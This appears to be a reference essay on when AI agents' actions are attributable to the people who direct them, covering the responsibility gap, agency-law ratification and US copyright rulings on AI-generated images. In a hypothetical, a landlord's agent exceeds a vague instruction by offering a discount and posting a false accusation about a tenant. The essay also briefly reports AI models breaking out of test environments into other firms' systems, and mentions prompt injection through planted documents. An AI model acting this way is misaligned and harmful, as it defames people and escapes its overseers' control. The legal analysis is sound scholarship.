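# When an AI agent's actions count as the responsibility of the people who direct it

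## What it means to attribute an AI agent's action to a person

An AI agent is a software system that pursues a goal over several steps and acts through tools such as a browser, an email account or a code editor. To attribute one of its actions to a person is to treat the action as that person's own, or at least as one that person must answer for. This matters in practice because AI agents now buy goods, send messages and change files for people who never see the individual steps, and because the software has no money to pay damages and cannot legally owe them. Courts and lawmakers already have rules for human helpers, employees, dangerous products and pictures that people make with machines. It is unsettled how far any of these rules apply to AI agents. Recent copyright rulings address human control over a machine in detail, but they may not be a good guide to the other areas.

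### From producing text to acting

A chatbot only returns text, so a person has to send any letter it writes, while an AI agent can send the letter itself. IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), a set of guidelines from Singapore's technology regulator, notes that there is no agreed definition of an AI agent, but that most agents plan, decide and act over several steps, with some independence, towards a goal that a user has set. An agent may use the same language model as a chatbot and differ only in what is built around the model, chiefly the tools that let it write to a database or make a payment.

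IMDA distinguishes an agent's action-space, which is the range of things it can do given its tools and permissions, from its autonomy, which is the degree to which it can decide how to reach the goal. An agent with a payment card and a rigid checklist can do real damage, but it follows steps that a person wrote. If an agent is free to choose its own steps but runs inside a sealed test environment, it can produce strange plans without affecting anyone. Attribution gets difficult when an agent has both wide access and loose instructions, and more difficult still when no human approves its steps beforehand and someone at most audits them afterwards.

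Cheong, Hua and colleagues, in *AI Agents Are Not Ready to be Agents*, describe a change in delegation in which the human specifies the ends and the system chooses the means. They imagine a traveller who asks for a flight home in time for a daughter's recital, and for a dentist's appointment to be moved if the two clash. The traveller does not choose the airline, the fare or the wording of the message to the dentist. A spreadsheet user, by contrast, chooses every operation, so there is little doubt that the operations are the user's. An agent's multistep plan can drift far from the original instruction, which *Operational Agency* (2026) notes obscures the link between what a person intended and what the AI did.

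An invented case illustrates most of the difficulties. A landlord has a tenant who is behind with the rent. The landlord subscribes to an AI agent, connects it to an email account and a local message board account, and gives it one instruction, "get the late rent paid". The agent emails the tenant a long letter from the landlord's address. It then sends a second email offering a discount on the arrears for prompt payment. Finally, it posts a false accusation on the message board that the tenant has cheated earlier landlords. The landlord read none of the three messages before they went out. The instruction neither mentioned discounts or message boards nor ruled them out.

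### The people behind an AI agent

The landlord is the operator, the person or organisation that gives an AI agent its task and permissions. The developer is the company that built the model. There are usually others between them. IMDA describes a chain from model developers through platform providers, tool suppliers and the firms that assemble the finished product, to the organisation that deploys it and the people who use it. One company can fill several of these roles. Two parties can also share what looks like a single role, as when a letting agency sets up the system and a clerk types the request.

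Several of these parties can steer the agent, and the operator may not know it. For example, a developer can use instructions the user never sees to make a shopping agent favour retailers that share revenue with the developer. This example comes from *Regulating Agentic Artificial Intelligence*, a survey of recent legal scholarship in The Regulatory Review. The survey also reports law professor Christina Lee's argument that such developers are "shadow principals". In agency law, a principal is the person for whom someone else acts, and Lee objects that the existing categories have no place for a developer who keeps influencing an agent that supposedly works for somebody else. Cheong and colleagues describe how outsiders can also steer an agent by planting instructions in a document it will read. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) leaves open whether responsibility should then lie with the agent's owner,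 the user who triggered the behaviour or the organisation that deployed the system.

Having fewer parties involved does not necessarily make it easier to attribute an AI agent's action to a person. In the summer of 2026, models from OpenAI and Anthropic broke out of their test environments and into other organisations' systems. Stan (2026) reported in *AI agents are breaking into companies on their own* that nobody was sure who was liable. When a company tests its own model, it is both developer and operator, but attribution is still difficult because no human told the model to break in.

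### Three questions inside "who is responsible?"

The landlord's case raises three questions that often have different answers: whose act the discount offer was, whether anyone did wrong in letting it happen, and who has to bear the cost.

Contract law treats the first question most clearly. UNCITRAL (2025), the United Nations commission on trade law, has published a model statute on automated contracting, with a guide for countries that want to adopt it. The guide explains attribution as linking an output to a person rather than to the system, or finding the person "behind" it, and treats the legal consequences as a separate question. An unexpected outcome does not by itself defeat attribution, so the discount could count as the landlord's offer even though it surprised the landlord and even if nobody behaved badly. The statute covers only the making and performing of contracts, so it does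 not help with the message board.

Whether a person did wrong depends on that person's own conduct, which need not include the act that caused the harm. Gabison and Xian (2025), in *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems*, list two such wrongs from American law, choosing a helper carelessly and failing to supervise one. They also point out that instructions to an AI agent are always incomplete, because writing down every scenario is impractical, and that the gaps leave room for unwanted side effects. "Get the late rent paid" is a very incomplete instruction, and the landlord may have been careless in giving it. Finding the landlord at fault for that carelessness would not require deciding that the landlord accused anyone.

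Showing that the landlord caused the false post would not be enough to justify blame. In *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies*, the philosophers Lauwaert and Oimann compare a scientist who stumbles and breaks a tube of poison with one who drops it on purpose. Both cause the deaths that follow, but only the second is blameworthy for causing them. Lauwaert and Oimann add another sense of responsibility, the duties that come with a role, such as keeping a laboratory safe. The landlord is plainly responsible for the false post in the causal sense, because it would not exist without the instruction.

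A person can owe compensation without having done anything wrong. An employer may owe it under vicarious liability, which is liability for another's wrong because of one's relation to the wrongdoer. A manufacturer may owe it for a defective product however careful it was, although Gabison and Xian note that software has features of both a product and a service, and that liability for harm from services usually depends on whether the provider took enough care. Contracts and insurance can then shift the cost to someone else. UNCITRAL acknowledges that attribution will ordinarily be a first step towards liability. The questions are therefore connected, but their answers can differ for the same person, and much of the disagreement about AI and responsibility seems to come from people answering different questions.

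### The responsibility gap

In *The responsibility gap* (2004), Andreas Matthias argued that no person could justly be held responsible for the actions of some machines. His argument starts from the premise that responsibility requires control. To have control, a person must know the relevant facts and be able to choose freely among alternative actions based on those facts.

Under this premise, the operator of an ordinary machine is responsible for what happens while it works as specified, and the manufacturer is responsible when it does not. The operating manual marks the boundary because it gives the operator control by telling them what the machine will do. Even a candle has an implicit manual. Someone who uses a candle properly and burns the house down is responsible for the fire, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible.

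A learning machine upsets the division because nobody can write a manual for it. Matthias described how programmers lose control in stages. A programmer who writes every line of a program can explain and correct it. The designer of a neural network (a program whose behaviour is stored in a mass of numerical weights) cannot read off what it has learned and can only test it from outside. If the machine also keeps learning by trial and error while in use, the designer has to permit errors because they are part of how it works.

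Matthias gave the example of a vehicle on Mars. In the first version, a technician steers it from Earth with radio signals that take twenty minutes to arrive, and it falls into a hole during a sandstorm. Nobody is at fault, and society absorbs the loss. In the second version, the vehicle learns from video images which ground is easy to cross, and again falls into a hole. The operator gave no command that led there. The programmer can reply that the method was sound and that the decision that led to the fall rested on data the vehicle gathered after landing. In a more troubling case, a robot pet learns that galloping saves its battery and runs into a small child. Matthias asked whether the manufacturer was responsible, or the parents who switched it on, or nobody. He used the term "responsibility gap" for cases in which nobody has enough control over a machine's actions to take responsibility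 for them. He thought society must either give up such machines, which he considered unrealistic, or face the gap.

A responsibility gap is easily confused with the "problem of many hands", in which several people are responsible and it is hard to work out who answers for what, and how far. Lauwaert and Oimann illustrate this problem with the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise*, which capsized off Zeebrugge in 1987, killing nearly 200 people. A crewman had left the doors open, somebody else had failed to check them, and the ship's design had faults of its own. In a true responsibility gap, no investigation, however good, would find anyone responsible. AI agents have long supply chains, so they are bound to produce many-hands problems, and some alleged responsibility gaps may turn out to be only problems of this kind.

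*The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) extends the argument to AI agents on the grounds that users, developers and deployers all lack complete control of an agent's behaviour. But complete control is a very demanding standard, since no employer has it over an employee. Matthias himself wrote of sufficient control, and the parties to a dispute would be arguing about how much control is sufficient.

His claim also seems stronger for moral responsibility than for legal liability. He deliberately treated the two together and concluded that the maker or operator could be neither morally responsible nor liable. But a rule that makes manufacturers pay for harm however careful they were doesn't require them to have predicted it. In his own first Mars case, a loss is shared even though nobody is to blame. Harm can therefore be compensated even when nobody can be blamed for it.

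### The reply that someone chose to deploy it

The common reply to Matthias is that people choose to put these machines to work. The landlord could have written to the tenant but gave the job to software, connected it to a public message board and did not check what it was about to post. *Agency and Architectural Limits* (2026) defends a strong version of this view. It calls the responsibility gap a "mirage" that appears only when people credit the system with partial agency, and argues that because the system can bear no responsibility, all of it stays with designers and operators. Lauwaert and Oimann argue more cautiously that autonomous systems do not necessarily create a gap, and that a gap would not necessarily be a problem.

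Matthias anticipated this reply. Discussing a learning elevator that strands an executive on the 34th floor, he allowed in a footnote that the manufacturer might be responsible for selling such elevators without proper warnings, but said that this was a different point. He was right, because choosing to deploy a machine is a separate act from what the machine then does. If the choice was reckless, the person who made it deserves blame for running the risk, but has not done everything the machine went on to do. Similarly, someone who lends a car to a drunk friend has done something wrong, but if the friend crashes, the lender was not the one driving. If the choice was sensible, because the system had a good record and the operator supervised it reasonably, there is little to blame the person who made it for.

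So the reply shrinks the gap without closing it. How far it shrinks depends on what the deployer could have foreseen and what else they could have done. Matthias thought society could not do without learning machines, which is plausible for sixteen elevators in a ninety-floor tower but much less so for a landlord with one late tenant. What a deployer can foresee has also changed, because he was writing about machines whose behaviour shifted as they learned on the job. An AI agent today typically runs on a model that has finished its training, and it surprises people mainly because its goal is open-ended and it meets unpredictable material. The landlord could not have predicted the particular accusation, but could more easily have predicted that an unsupervised agent with a public account might post something false.

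### Where a test might come from

If choosing to deploy an AI agent is not enough to attribute its act to a person, something more specific has to connect the two, and existing rules suggest several possibilities. Agency law binds a principal to the dealings of a legal agent, a person with power to act for another, when those dealings fall within the agent's authority. Under the doctrine of ratification, a person who knowingly accepts an unauthorised act afterwards is bound as if they had authorised it from the start. Employers answer for employees largely because they have the right to control how the work is done, even if they never use it. Negligence requires a failure to take reasonable care, while fraud and many crimes require that somebody meant or knew something. In the debate over autonomous weapons, the leading proposal is meaningful human control, which means enough control for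 people to answer for what the weapon does.

Copyright is a natural place to start because copyright law has long addressed when something made with a machine is a person's work. The facts also resemble those of an AI agent's action, in that a person gives a short instruction, a machine supplies nearly all the detail, and an official has to decide whether the result belongs to the person. American copyright requires human authorship, meaning that a human determined the protected expression. In 2025, the US Copyright Office concluded that "prompts alone do not provide sufficient human control" to make a user the author (quoted in *Fluid Agency in AI Systems*, 2026).

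The comparison between authorship and responsibility for harm has some support. *Causing Copyright*, an article in the *Columbia Law Review*, treats authorship as a kind of causation and builds its account on an analogy with tort, the law of civil wrongs. UNCITRAL also mentions authorship as a setting in which the law links a machine's output to a person. One reason for caution is that copyright confers a benefit, so an applicant has an incentive to emphasize their control over the machine, while a landlord facing a claim over a false accusation would want to minimize it.

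## Instructions: when copyright treats machine output as a person's work

Copyright protects the way someone expresses an idea, not the idea itself. Someone who paints a cat in spectacles has a copyright in that picture, but anyone else can paint their own. A person therefore has to supply expression to count as an author in American law. In 1989 the Supreme Court described the author as "the person who translates an idea into a fixed, tangible expression". The Court held in *Feist* (1991), a dispute over a telephone directory, that hard work alone does not earn a copyright, though the law requires only very slight creativity. An applicant has to show that the expression came from them.

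This is harder to show when a machine produced the expression. *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence, Part 2* (2025), from the U.S. Copyright Office, the agency that registers copyright claims, is the fullest official treatment. It concludes that prompts alone give the user too little control over the output to count as its author, based on much older cases about cameras, printers and hired artists.

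### Photographers and film directors

The Supreme Court first faced the problem in *Burrow-Giles Lithographic Co. v. Sarony* (1884). A printing company had copied Napoleon Sarony's portrait of Oscar Wilde and argued that a photograph has no human author because a machine makes it. The Court disagreed. It defined an author as the person "to whom anything owes its origin" and noted that Sarony had posed Wilde, chosen and arranged the costume and draperies, arranged the light and shade, and evoked Wilde's expression. Sarony had decided most of what the camera would record before he exposed the plate.

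Photographers do not automatically get a copyright in everything their cameras record. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Defendants’ Response to Plaintiff’s Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026), a brief opposing the artist Jason Allen, stresses this limit. It cites *Harney v. Sony Pictures*, a case about a photograph of a father carrying his daughter piggyback in front of a church. The appeals court held that the photographer's copyright did not cover the pose, the clothes or the church against a blue sky. Sarony, by contrast, would have had a claim to a pose because he arranged his sitter.

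Sarony may not have done all of this himself. Allen's lawyers cited a law review article for the claim that Sarony relied on assistants to stage the scene and operate the camera. The government replied that the Court had not considered any such contributions. That is true, but it leaves open whether the leading case on machines also involved a good deal of delegation to people.

A New York federal court dealt with delegation directly in *Lindsay v. R.M.S. Titanic* (1999). Lindsay had directed a documentary about the wreck of the *Titanic*. The defendants argued that he had no rights in the underwater footage because he had never dived to the ship and so had not filmed it himself. The court rejected that argument, citing the "high degree of control" he had exercised over the filming and calling him the "driving force behind the final film product".

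Ginsburg and Budiardjo's 2019 law review article *Authors and Machines* divides authorship into conception and execution. By conception they mean a detailed creative plan, well beyond a general idea for a work. Execution means giving that plan concrete form. An author needs both, but can have other people carry out the execution. A secretary who takes dictation is not an author, and neither is a welder who builds a sculpture from an artist's model, provided that they keep to the task and add no creative conception of their own.

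Ginsburg and Budiardjo use an example from *The Little Prince*, in which the boy orders a stranded airman, "Draw me a sheep!" The boy is not the author of the drawing, because the airman had to work out what the sheep would look like. If the boy had specified the length and curl of the fleece, the roundness of the body and whether the eyes were open, he might have shared the authorship. He would have been the sole author only if the airman had made no expressive choices, which Ginsburg and Budiardjo think unlikely when someone draws by hand.

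The landlord who told an AI agent to "get the late rent paid" gave even less instruction than the boy did. The landlord did not ask for an email or say what one should contain, so on this account the landlord would not be the author of the emails. It is less clear who would be. Ginsburg and Budiardjo consider even the most advanced machines of their time "little more than faithful agents" of the people who design or use them, so they look for an author among those people. A designer might qualify if the machine makes a whole work at the push of a button. If both the designer and the user are too remote from the result, Ginsburg and Budiardjo accept that it has no author.

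### Why a prompt is not enough

The Copyright Office asked for public comments in 2023 and received more than 10,000, about half of which dealt with whether AI output can be copyrighted. Its analysis first distinguishes AI that helps a person express something from AI that replaces the person's creativity. A film studio that uses AI to make an actor look younger, or to remove a crowd from a shot, keeps its copyright in the film. A songwriter who asks a chatbot for ideas and then writes the song also keeps the copyright. The Office looks at how someone used the AI, because the same program can support a person's creativity in one project and replace it in another.

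A prompt is the text in which a user describes the output they want. The U.S. Copyright Office regards prompts as instructions that convey ideas, and compares them to the directions people give when they hire someone. Courts have usually refused to treat the hiring party as an author. In one case, a woman who told programmers what tasks a piece of software should perform and how it should sort data, but wrote none of the code, was not an author. Nor was a builder who gave a draftsman a thumbnail sketch of a floor plan and approved the finished drawings. A 1989 Supreme Court case concerned a charity that had commissioned a sculpture, and a lower court in the same dispute made clear that even detailed suggestions from the charity were not enough.

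The exception is *Andrien*, in which a man gave a printer a collection of maps to combine. The printer adjusted the scales, relettered the street names and marked diving sites at the man's specific direction. The court held that the man was the author because the printer had not changed the substance of his expression. The court said that someone can delegate the making of a work and remain its author if the delegated task is "rote or mechanical transcription".

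So the Office had to decide whether an image generator is more like Andrien's printer or the builder's draftsman. As a test, it asked Google's Gemini for a photograph of a bespectacled cat in a robe, reading the Sunday newspaper and smoking a pipe, in foggy and stormy weather, and added "highly detailed wood" and terms about lighting and focus. The picture had the cat, the glasses and the pipe, but not the wood. Gemini supplied the cat's breed, colouring, pose and facial expression, which the prompt had left open, and added a human hand holding the newspaper, which nobody had asked for. When the Office ran the same prompt again, the picture was very different. The Office concluded that the system was largely responsible for the expression in the output. It thought this even clearer where a system rewrites the prompt before using it, as ChatGPT did when it passed requests to the image model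 DALL·E 3.

The cat experiment is a single example and so is weak evidence by itself, but it illustrates what the Office means by control. The Office means control over how the system turns a description into a particular picture. A person who writes a prompt can control the picture's subject without having this kind of control.

The Office found the comparison with a commissioned artist useful but imperfect. A patron can oversee a human artist, direct the work and understand what the artist contributes, but the user of an image generator can do much less of this. On that reasoning, a prompter has a weaker claim than a patron, and even a patron usually has no claim. A human artist can also be a joint author, or make a work for hire, which belongs to the employer from the start. An AI system can do neither, because it is not a legal author and cannot enter into a contract.

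A few commenters argued that repeatedly revising a prompt can give the user more control. The Office replied that the time and effort are irrelevant, because copyright does not reward labour, and that each new prompt gives the user more pictures to pick from but no more control over any one of them. The first point is well established, but the second depends on how the software works, so it could become false when the software changes.

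Other commenters compared prompting to the drip paintings of Jackson Pollock, who could not have known exactly where the paint would land. The Office replied that Pollock chose the colours, the number of layers and the placement of each addition, and carried out those choices with his own body. It seems right that chance does not defeat authorship if a person still determines most of the expression. Conversely, Midjourney, another popular image generator, lets users fix a "seed", a starting number, so that the same prompt gives nearly the same picture each time, but a user who can repeat a picture has not necessarily decided what is in it. So the variation between two runs of the cat prompt is evidence that the user lacked control, but it is not the reason they were not the author.

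The Office said it would reconsider if AI systems one day let users determine the expression so closely that the machine's part becomes mechanical. It also noted that progress might instead give people less control, with systems improving users' prompts automatically.

### Human contributions that do count

A person can have a copyright in part of an image or text that AI helped to make. The U.S. Copyright Office accepts claims to human material that remains visible in the output, human changes to the output, and the creative selection and arrangement of outputs by a person.

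Two works by the artist Kris Kashtanova illustrate two of these. For *Rose Enigma*, Kashtanova drew a masked face with rosebuds by hand, gave the drawing to an AI system, and asked for a photorealistic cyborg with flowers coming out of her head. The result kept the outline of the mask, the placement of the features and the arrangement of the stems. The Office registered the image, but only for the human drawing still perceptible in it, and Kashtanova gave up any claim to the realistic lips, lighting and shadows. For an earlier comic book, *Zarya of the Dawn*, the Office registered Kashtanova's text and the arrangement of words and pictures, but not the individual pictures, which Midjourney generated.

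Putting your own work into the machine is not always enough to get copyright in the output. Another applicant had an AI painting program apply the style of Van Gogh's *The Starry Night* to a photograph he had taken. The Office refused to register the result because the photograph was no longer clearly visible in it.

Editing can also make machine output a person's work. Midjourney lets a user select part of a picture and regenerate only that part, for example to replace a meadow path with a stream. The Office thinks such tools, unlike prompts alone, can let a user control individual elements and their placement. Whether the edits are creative enough for copyright depends on the case.

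The rule is therefore less restrictive than headlines suggest. The Office had registered hundreds of works containing AI material by January 2025, and a year later its lawyers said the number was in the thousands. The Office asks applicants to exclude any AI material that makes up more than a trivial part of the work, which they can do in a brief statement.

### Thaler and the machine named as author

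The best-known American case on AI and copyright decided very little about prompts. Stephen Thaler applied to register the image *A Recent Entrance to Paradise* and named his AI system, the Creativity Machine, as its only author. He said a computer algorithm had created the image autonomously. The Copyright Office refused, and a district court upheld the refusal in 2023, noting that by his own account Thaler had played no role in using the AI to make the image.

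In *Thaler v. Perlmutter* (2025), the D.C. Circuit agreed that the Copyright Act requires a human author. It relied on the wording of the statute, which includes provisions that make little sense for a machine. For example, a copyright generally lasts for the author's life plus 70 years, and an author's widow, widower or children can inherit certain rights. On March 2, 2026, the Supreme Court declined to review the case (Mills, *Supreme Court Lets Stand Ruling That Bars AI Copyright*, 2026).

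Thaler also argued that he was himself the author because he had built and used the machine. The D.C. Circuit did not consider this argument, since he had not raised it with the Copyright Office. The court held that the Creativity Machine was not an author, but did not decide what a person has to do to become the author of a machine's output.

### Allen's 624 prompts

That question is at the centre of *Allen v. Perlmutter*. Jason Allen used Midjourney to make *Théâtre D'opéra Spatial*, which won first place in the digital art competition at the Colorado State Fair in 2022. By his own account, he entered prompts at least 624 times. For each prompt, Midjourney produced a grid of four images. Allen picked one, had the system make four variations of it, and chose the one he found acceptable. He then enlarged it, retouched it in Photoshop, and enlarged it again with another AI program.

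The Office was willing to register Allen's own changes if he gave up any claim to the underlying image. He refused and sued in September 2024. In a motion quoted in IPWatchdog's *AI Artist Challenges Copyright Office Denial of AI-Assisted Work* (2025), his lawyers said the picture could not be called ordinary because it "literally won a state art competition". The government answered that it had never questioned the picture's originality. It also accepted that using a machine does not rule out authorship and that an author need not make the work by hand. It objected that most of the creative choices visible in the picture were not Allen's. Allen also says that he made the image his own by choosing it, an argument about approval rather than instruction.

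In its January 2026 brief, the U.S. Copyright Office offered several kinds of evidence that Allen's prompts had not controlled the image, starting with his own description of them. He said they covered the subject, the type of scene, the tone, the use of colour, the composition and the style or era, all of which the Office called ideas. He did not claim to have specified the number of people, the designs of their dresses or the position of the light sources.

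The government then cited Midjourney's instructions for users, in which the company recommended short, simple prompts and warned that the system did not understand grammar or sentence structure as humans do. A user who asked for a party with "no cake" would probably get a cake. Midjourney also told users that "anything you leave out will be randomized".

The brief also included sample images. A request for a happy white bunny with low ears produced four different bunnies, several with their ears up, one with an ear missing and at least one that looked unhappy. "Celadon owl pitcher" produced twelve green owl-shaped pitchers that differed in shape, shade and eye colour. A longer prompt for an elderly woman as a hologram inside a *Star Trek* spaceship produced a picture of a woman who was not elderly, in a generic science-fiction setting.

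Together this is good evidence that Midjourney followed instructions loosely in 2022, but it is weaker evidence about Allen's picture, because none of the sample prompts were his. He refused to disclose his own, saying that it would be like explaining a magic trick. This weakens his case, since the best way to prove that his prompts determined the image would be to compare the two.

The government also said there was no sign that the first 623 prompts had influenced how Midjourney processed the 624th, and that at each stage Allen could only accept a whole image or reject it and try again. This seems slightly overstated, because the variations feature let him ask for more pictures like one he had chosen, a crude way of steering. Earlier results could also have influenced later ones through Allen, who could look at each picture before writing the next prompt. The government could reply that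 he was only refining an idea, and Allen's own lawyers wrote that he had "refined this idea over 600 times".

The government also made a more general argument in its brief, that no written description could cover every important element of a complex image, so Midjourney must have supplied many of them however detailed Allen's prompts were. This is harder to accept because, although it is probably true, it would be equally true of a film director's instructions to a camera crew. Lindsay cannot have specified every element of footage shot at the bottom of the Atlantic, but the court still accepted that he could have rights in it. Any difference between the two men must lie in how closely each could direct and correct the work.

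The judge had not ruled when Romano Law published *AI-Assisted Art Faces Another Copyright Test* (2026) on July 7, and no ruling seems to have followed by early December. A decision may also settle less than people hope. In such cases the court decides whether the agency acted arbitrarily or unlawfully, and it defers to the agency on the facts. Allen could lose simply because he would not disclaim material he did not make. The government's lawyers also set aside the image models from early 2025, which can revise a picture from plain-English instructions.

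### The case for detailed prompts

The law professors Pamela Samuelson, Christopher Jon Sprigman and Matthew Sag told the Office in 2023 that a person should count as the author of an AI system's output if their prompts are detailed enough that the output reflects "that person's original conception of the work."

The Office and the professors both think that a person could in principle control a machine's output through words. They disagree about the factual question of how closely image generators follow detailed instructions, and about how much the machine may add. The Office took its standard from *Andrien*, where the printer's contribution had to be mechanical. The professors would allow the machine to fill in some details as long as the result still matched what the person had in mind. Their standard seems to fit *Lindsay* better, because a crew filming a shipwreck presumably made some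 choices of its own.

The economist Joshua Gans goes further in *The US Copyright Office is Anti-Prompt*. He argues that AI is a tool like a camera or a typewriter, and that anyone who uses it to make a work should get full protection. He points out that cameras already focus themselves and that the winners of comedy wildlife photography awards owe much of their success to luck. He also thinks that trying to separate human from machine contributions will be costly and chaotic, because nearly all digital work now has some AI in it.

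The autofocus comparison is weak, since a photographer with autofocus still decides where to point the camera. The wildlife comparison is better. The Office answers that copyright in a wildlife photograph rests mainly on the photographer's choice of angle, location, speed and exposure, so the photographer does not own a squirrel's expression. In practice, though, this thin copyright usually lets the photographer stop others from copying the whole picture, while a prompter with an equally lucky result cannot stop anyone. Gans is right that the two get very different treatment, even if the photographer contributed something the prompter did not.

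The newer models may be a bigger problem for the Office than either argument. Suppose a user asks for a cat, then for grey fur, then for the left paw to rest on the newspaper, and each request changes only one element. This is much less like rolling dice than like marking a region of a picture and editing it, which the Office already accepts can count as authorship. Many of the requests would be too simple to protect individually, but a long series could add up to a creative arrangement. The Office explicitly limited its conclusion about prompts alone to the technology available in January 2025, and it would be a mistake to treat that conclusion as permanent.

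### China and the United Kingdom

In November 2023, the Beijing Internet Court had already reached a different result in *Li v. Liu*. Li had made a picture with the image generator Stable Diffusion and sued Liu for infringing his rights in it. Like the American courts, the Beijing court accepted that only a human can be an author, but it found that Li was the picture's author. According to the U.S. Copyright Office's account of the judgment, the court relied on Li's selection of more than 150 prompts and his later adjustments and modifications, which it took as signs of "intellectual achievements" and personal expression.

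Allen says he entered prompts more than four times as often as Li. Li's adjustments may explain part of the difference in outcome, since American law would also protect edits that were creative enough. But the Copyright Office would have limited Li's claim to the edits, whereas the Beijing court treated him as the author of the image. The court took repeated prompting and adjustment as evidence that a person was shaping the picture, while the Office takes repeated prompting mainly as evidence that the person could not get what they wanted. The Chinese decision does not bind other courts. South Korean guidance is closer to the American position, while Japanese guidance calls for judging each case individually, considering the amount and content of the prompts.

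The UK Parliament passed a different kind of rule in 1988. It gives computer-generated works with no human author fifty years of protection from when they are made. Under this rule, the author is whoever undertakes "the arrangements necessary for the creation of the work", even if that person did not conceive the expression or control how the machine produced it. Hong Kong and New Zealand have similar provisions, and India's refers to the person who "causes the work to be created".

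When someone types a prompt into a commercial image generator, it is unclear who makes the necessary arrangements. The user starts the process, but the company built the model and runs the computers. The British government reviewed the rule in 2021 and 2022, found no case that applied it to AI, and left it unchanged. In December 2024 the government opened a new consultation that covered computer-generated works, and the rule was still in force in January 2025.

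Under a rule like this, the landlord would have a much better claim to the AI agent's emails than under American law. The landlord subscribed to the service, connected the email account and set the goal, and the emails would not exist without these arrangements. The company that assembled the agent could make a similar argument about its own part.

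## Approval: whether accepting a result makes it one's own

Jason Allen's other argument is that he made his prize-winning picture his own by choosing it. Many people feel the same way about a letter they read, liked and sent, whoever drafted it. The U.S. Copyright Office rejects the argument. But under agency law's doctrine of ratification, a person who later accepts what someone else did without permission can be bound by it.

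### Adopting an accident

Some people who answered the Office's 2023 request for comments called Allen's idea "authorship by adoption". According to the law firm Schwabe, they argued that choosing the output, among many, that best matches what one had in mind takes judgment, and that this judgment should be enough for copyright.

The best legal support for the view that accepting a result makes it one's own is *Alfred Bell & Co. Ltd. v. Catalda Fine Arts, Inc. et al* (1951), a decision of the Second Circuit, a federal appeals court. Alfred Bell held copyrights in mezzotint engravings of paintings that were themselves out of copyright. The defendants copied the engravings and argued that a reproduction of an old painting could not have its own copyright. The court held that it could if the engraver had contributed more than a trivial variation, even unintentionally. If bad eyesight or a clap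 of thunder made a copyist alter the image by accident, and he liked the result, he "may adopt it as his and copyright it". In a footnote, the judge retold Plutarch's story of a painter who could not get the foam around a horse's mouth right, threw his sponge in a rage, and got the effect he wanted from the splash.

The U.S. Copyright Office replied in its brief against Allen that the passage about accidents was dictum, a remark unnecessary to the court's decision and not binding on later courts. This seems right, since there was evidence that the engravers weren't trying to imitate the paintings exactly. The Office argued more convincingly that the thunder changed what the engraver's own hand did. The court let him claim his own accident, which is different from letting him claim someone else's work by approving it. The Office compared Allen to the builder who approved a draftsman's floor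 plans and got no copyright in them. Allen's lawyers had accepted that picking out one shell on a beach may not make someone its owner.

The sponge is a harder case, because the painter did not decide the shape of the foam any more than Allen decided the folds of a dress. But he had painted the horse, and he needed luck only for a small patch. If Midjourney had supplied only the foam, the Office would presumably have let Allen register the horse. So the painter's claim to the picture seems to depend less on his accepting the splash than on how much of the picture he had painted himself.

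The US Copyright Office's 2025 report concludes that, however often someone revises a prompt, the final picture shows "the user's acceptance of the AI system's interpretation" (quoted in the National Law Review's *USCO Releases Part 2 of its Report on Copyright and Artificial Intelligence*, 2025). *USCO Issues 2nd Report on Artificial Intelligence*, on the copyright blog The Illusion of More, explains that authorship by adoption is roughly like claiming copyright in a work one has found. The National Law Review article points out that many artists also keep small accidents on the canvas, but those artists, like Pollock, make the marks themselves. Someone who keeps one image out of four shows taste, but no more gains copyright by choosing it than a collector does by choosing a painting.

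### How ratification works

A person, called the principal, ratifies an earlier act by someone else by affirming it. The act then has effect "as if done by an agent acting with actual authority", meaning permission the principal had given. This definition comes from section 4.01 of the Restatement (Third) of Agency, one of the summaries of American law published by the American Law Institute, a body of judges, lawyers and professors. Deborah DeMott, the law professor who led the drafting of that Restatement, describes the doctrine in *Ratification* as a compromise between respecting the principal's consent and being fair to the outsider who dealt with the agent.

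Section 4.03 limits ratification to acts that someone did, or claimed to do, on the principal's behalf. In one case, a person who received an unlawful advertising text message from one company argued that five others had ratified it. The court held that they could not have ratified it unless the sender was their agent or had claimed to be. If the landlord's AI agent were a person, it would easily meet this condition, because it wrote to the tenant from the landlord's address. Since it is not, a court would have to extend the doctrine by analogy. The law firm Venable, in *Rogue AI Agents Won’t Be Testifying—You Will*, notes that American courts have not yet squarely addressed how to do this.

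The principal must also assent, in words or through conduct that shows consent. *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (Desai and Riedl, 2026) mentions the head of an online company who honoured the wrong prices that his software had quoted to customers. If those quotes did not already bind the company, honouring them was clearly assent. Other conduct is more ambiguous. In *Siener v. Zeff*, a lawyer settled his client's injury claim for $25,000 without permission, cashed the cheque and disappeared with the money. The client recovered the same sum from a fund that compensates victims of dishonest lawyers, and the insurer on the other side argued that the client had ratified the settlement by taking this money. A Colorado appeals court held that he had not clearly done so, because nothing he had signed said that taking the money would ratify it.

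Assent counts only if the principal knows the material facts. The Ninth Circuit's *4.7 Ratification*, a model jury instruction, requires a "conscious and affirmative decision to approve" with full knowledge of the relevant events. A California decision quoted in Justia's *CACI No. 3710. Ratification* requires the same knowledge when the assent is only implied. However, Section 4.06 of the Restatement protects only people who did not realise that they lacked the facts, so someone who accepts a result knowing that they have not checked it may still be bound by it.

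Under section 4.07, the principal must accept the whole transaction or none of it. A principal who keeps a contract also takes on the consequences of any lies the agent told to get it. Under sections 4.04 and 4.05, the principal must also have legal capacity when ratifying, and must act before changed circumstances would make ratification unfair to the outsider. DeMott explains the danger by comparing the power to ratify to a financial option. If an agent agrees to buy goods without permission, the principal could wait and ratify only if the price rises. American law reduces this advantage by letting the outsider withdraw before the principal ratifies. In Germany, the outsider can demand an answer, and two weeks of silence counts as a refusal.

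Suppose the landlord's tenant accepts the discount and pays the reduced sum. If the landlord has read the email and writes back to thank the tenant for settling the arrears, the landlord has effectively ratified the discount. If the landlord has not read it and thinks the money is a part-payment, there is no ratification. Merely keeping the money, even after reading the email, is not strong evidence of ratification. DeMott notes that a principal may have an independent claim to the benefit, and the landlord was owed the rent anyway.

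In the United States, ratification also applies to wrongs such as defamation, and it is usually the injured person who relies on it. It can even expose an employer to punitive damages. The landlord could therefore become answerable for the false post by finding and endorsing it. It is less clear whether simply leaving it up would be enough. Venable warns that a company may ratify an unauthorised act that it leaves "unchallenged". DeMott's more careful account is the better guide. She says that silence by itself is not consent, even with full knowledge, but can become consent if, for example, past dealings have led the other party to expect an objection.

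### Why later assent can bind but cannot make an author

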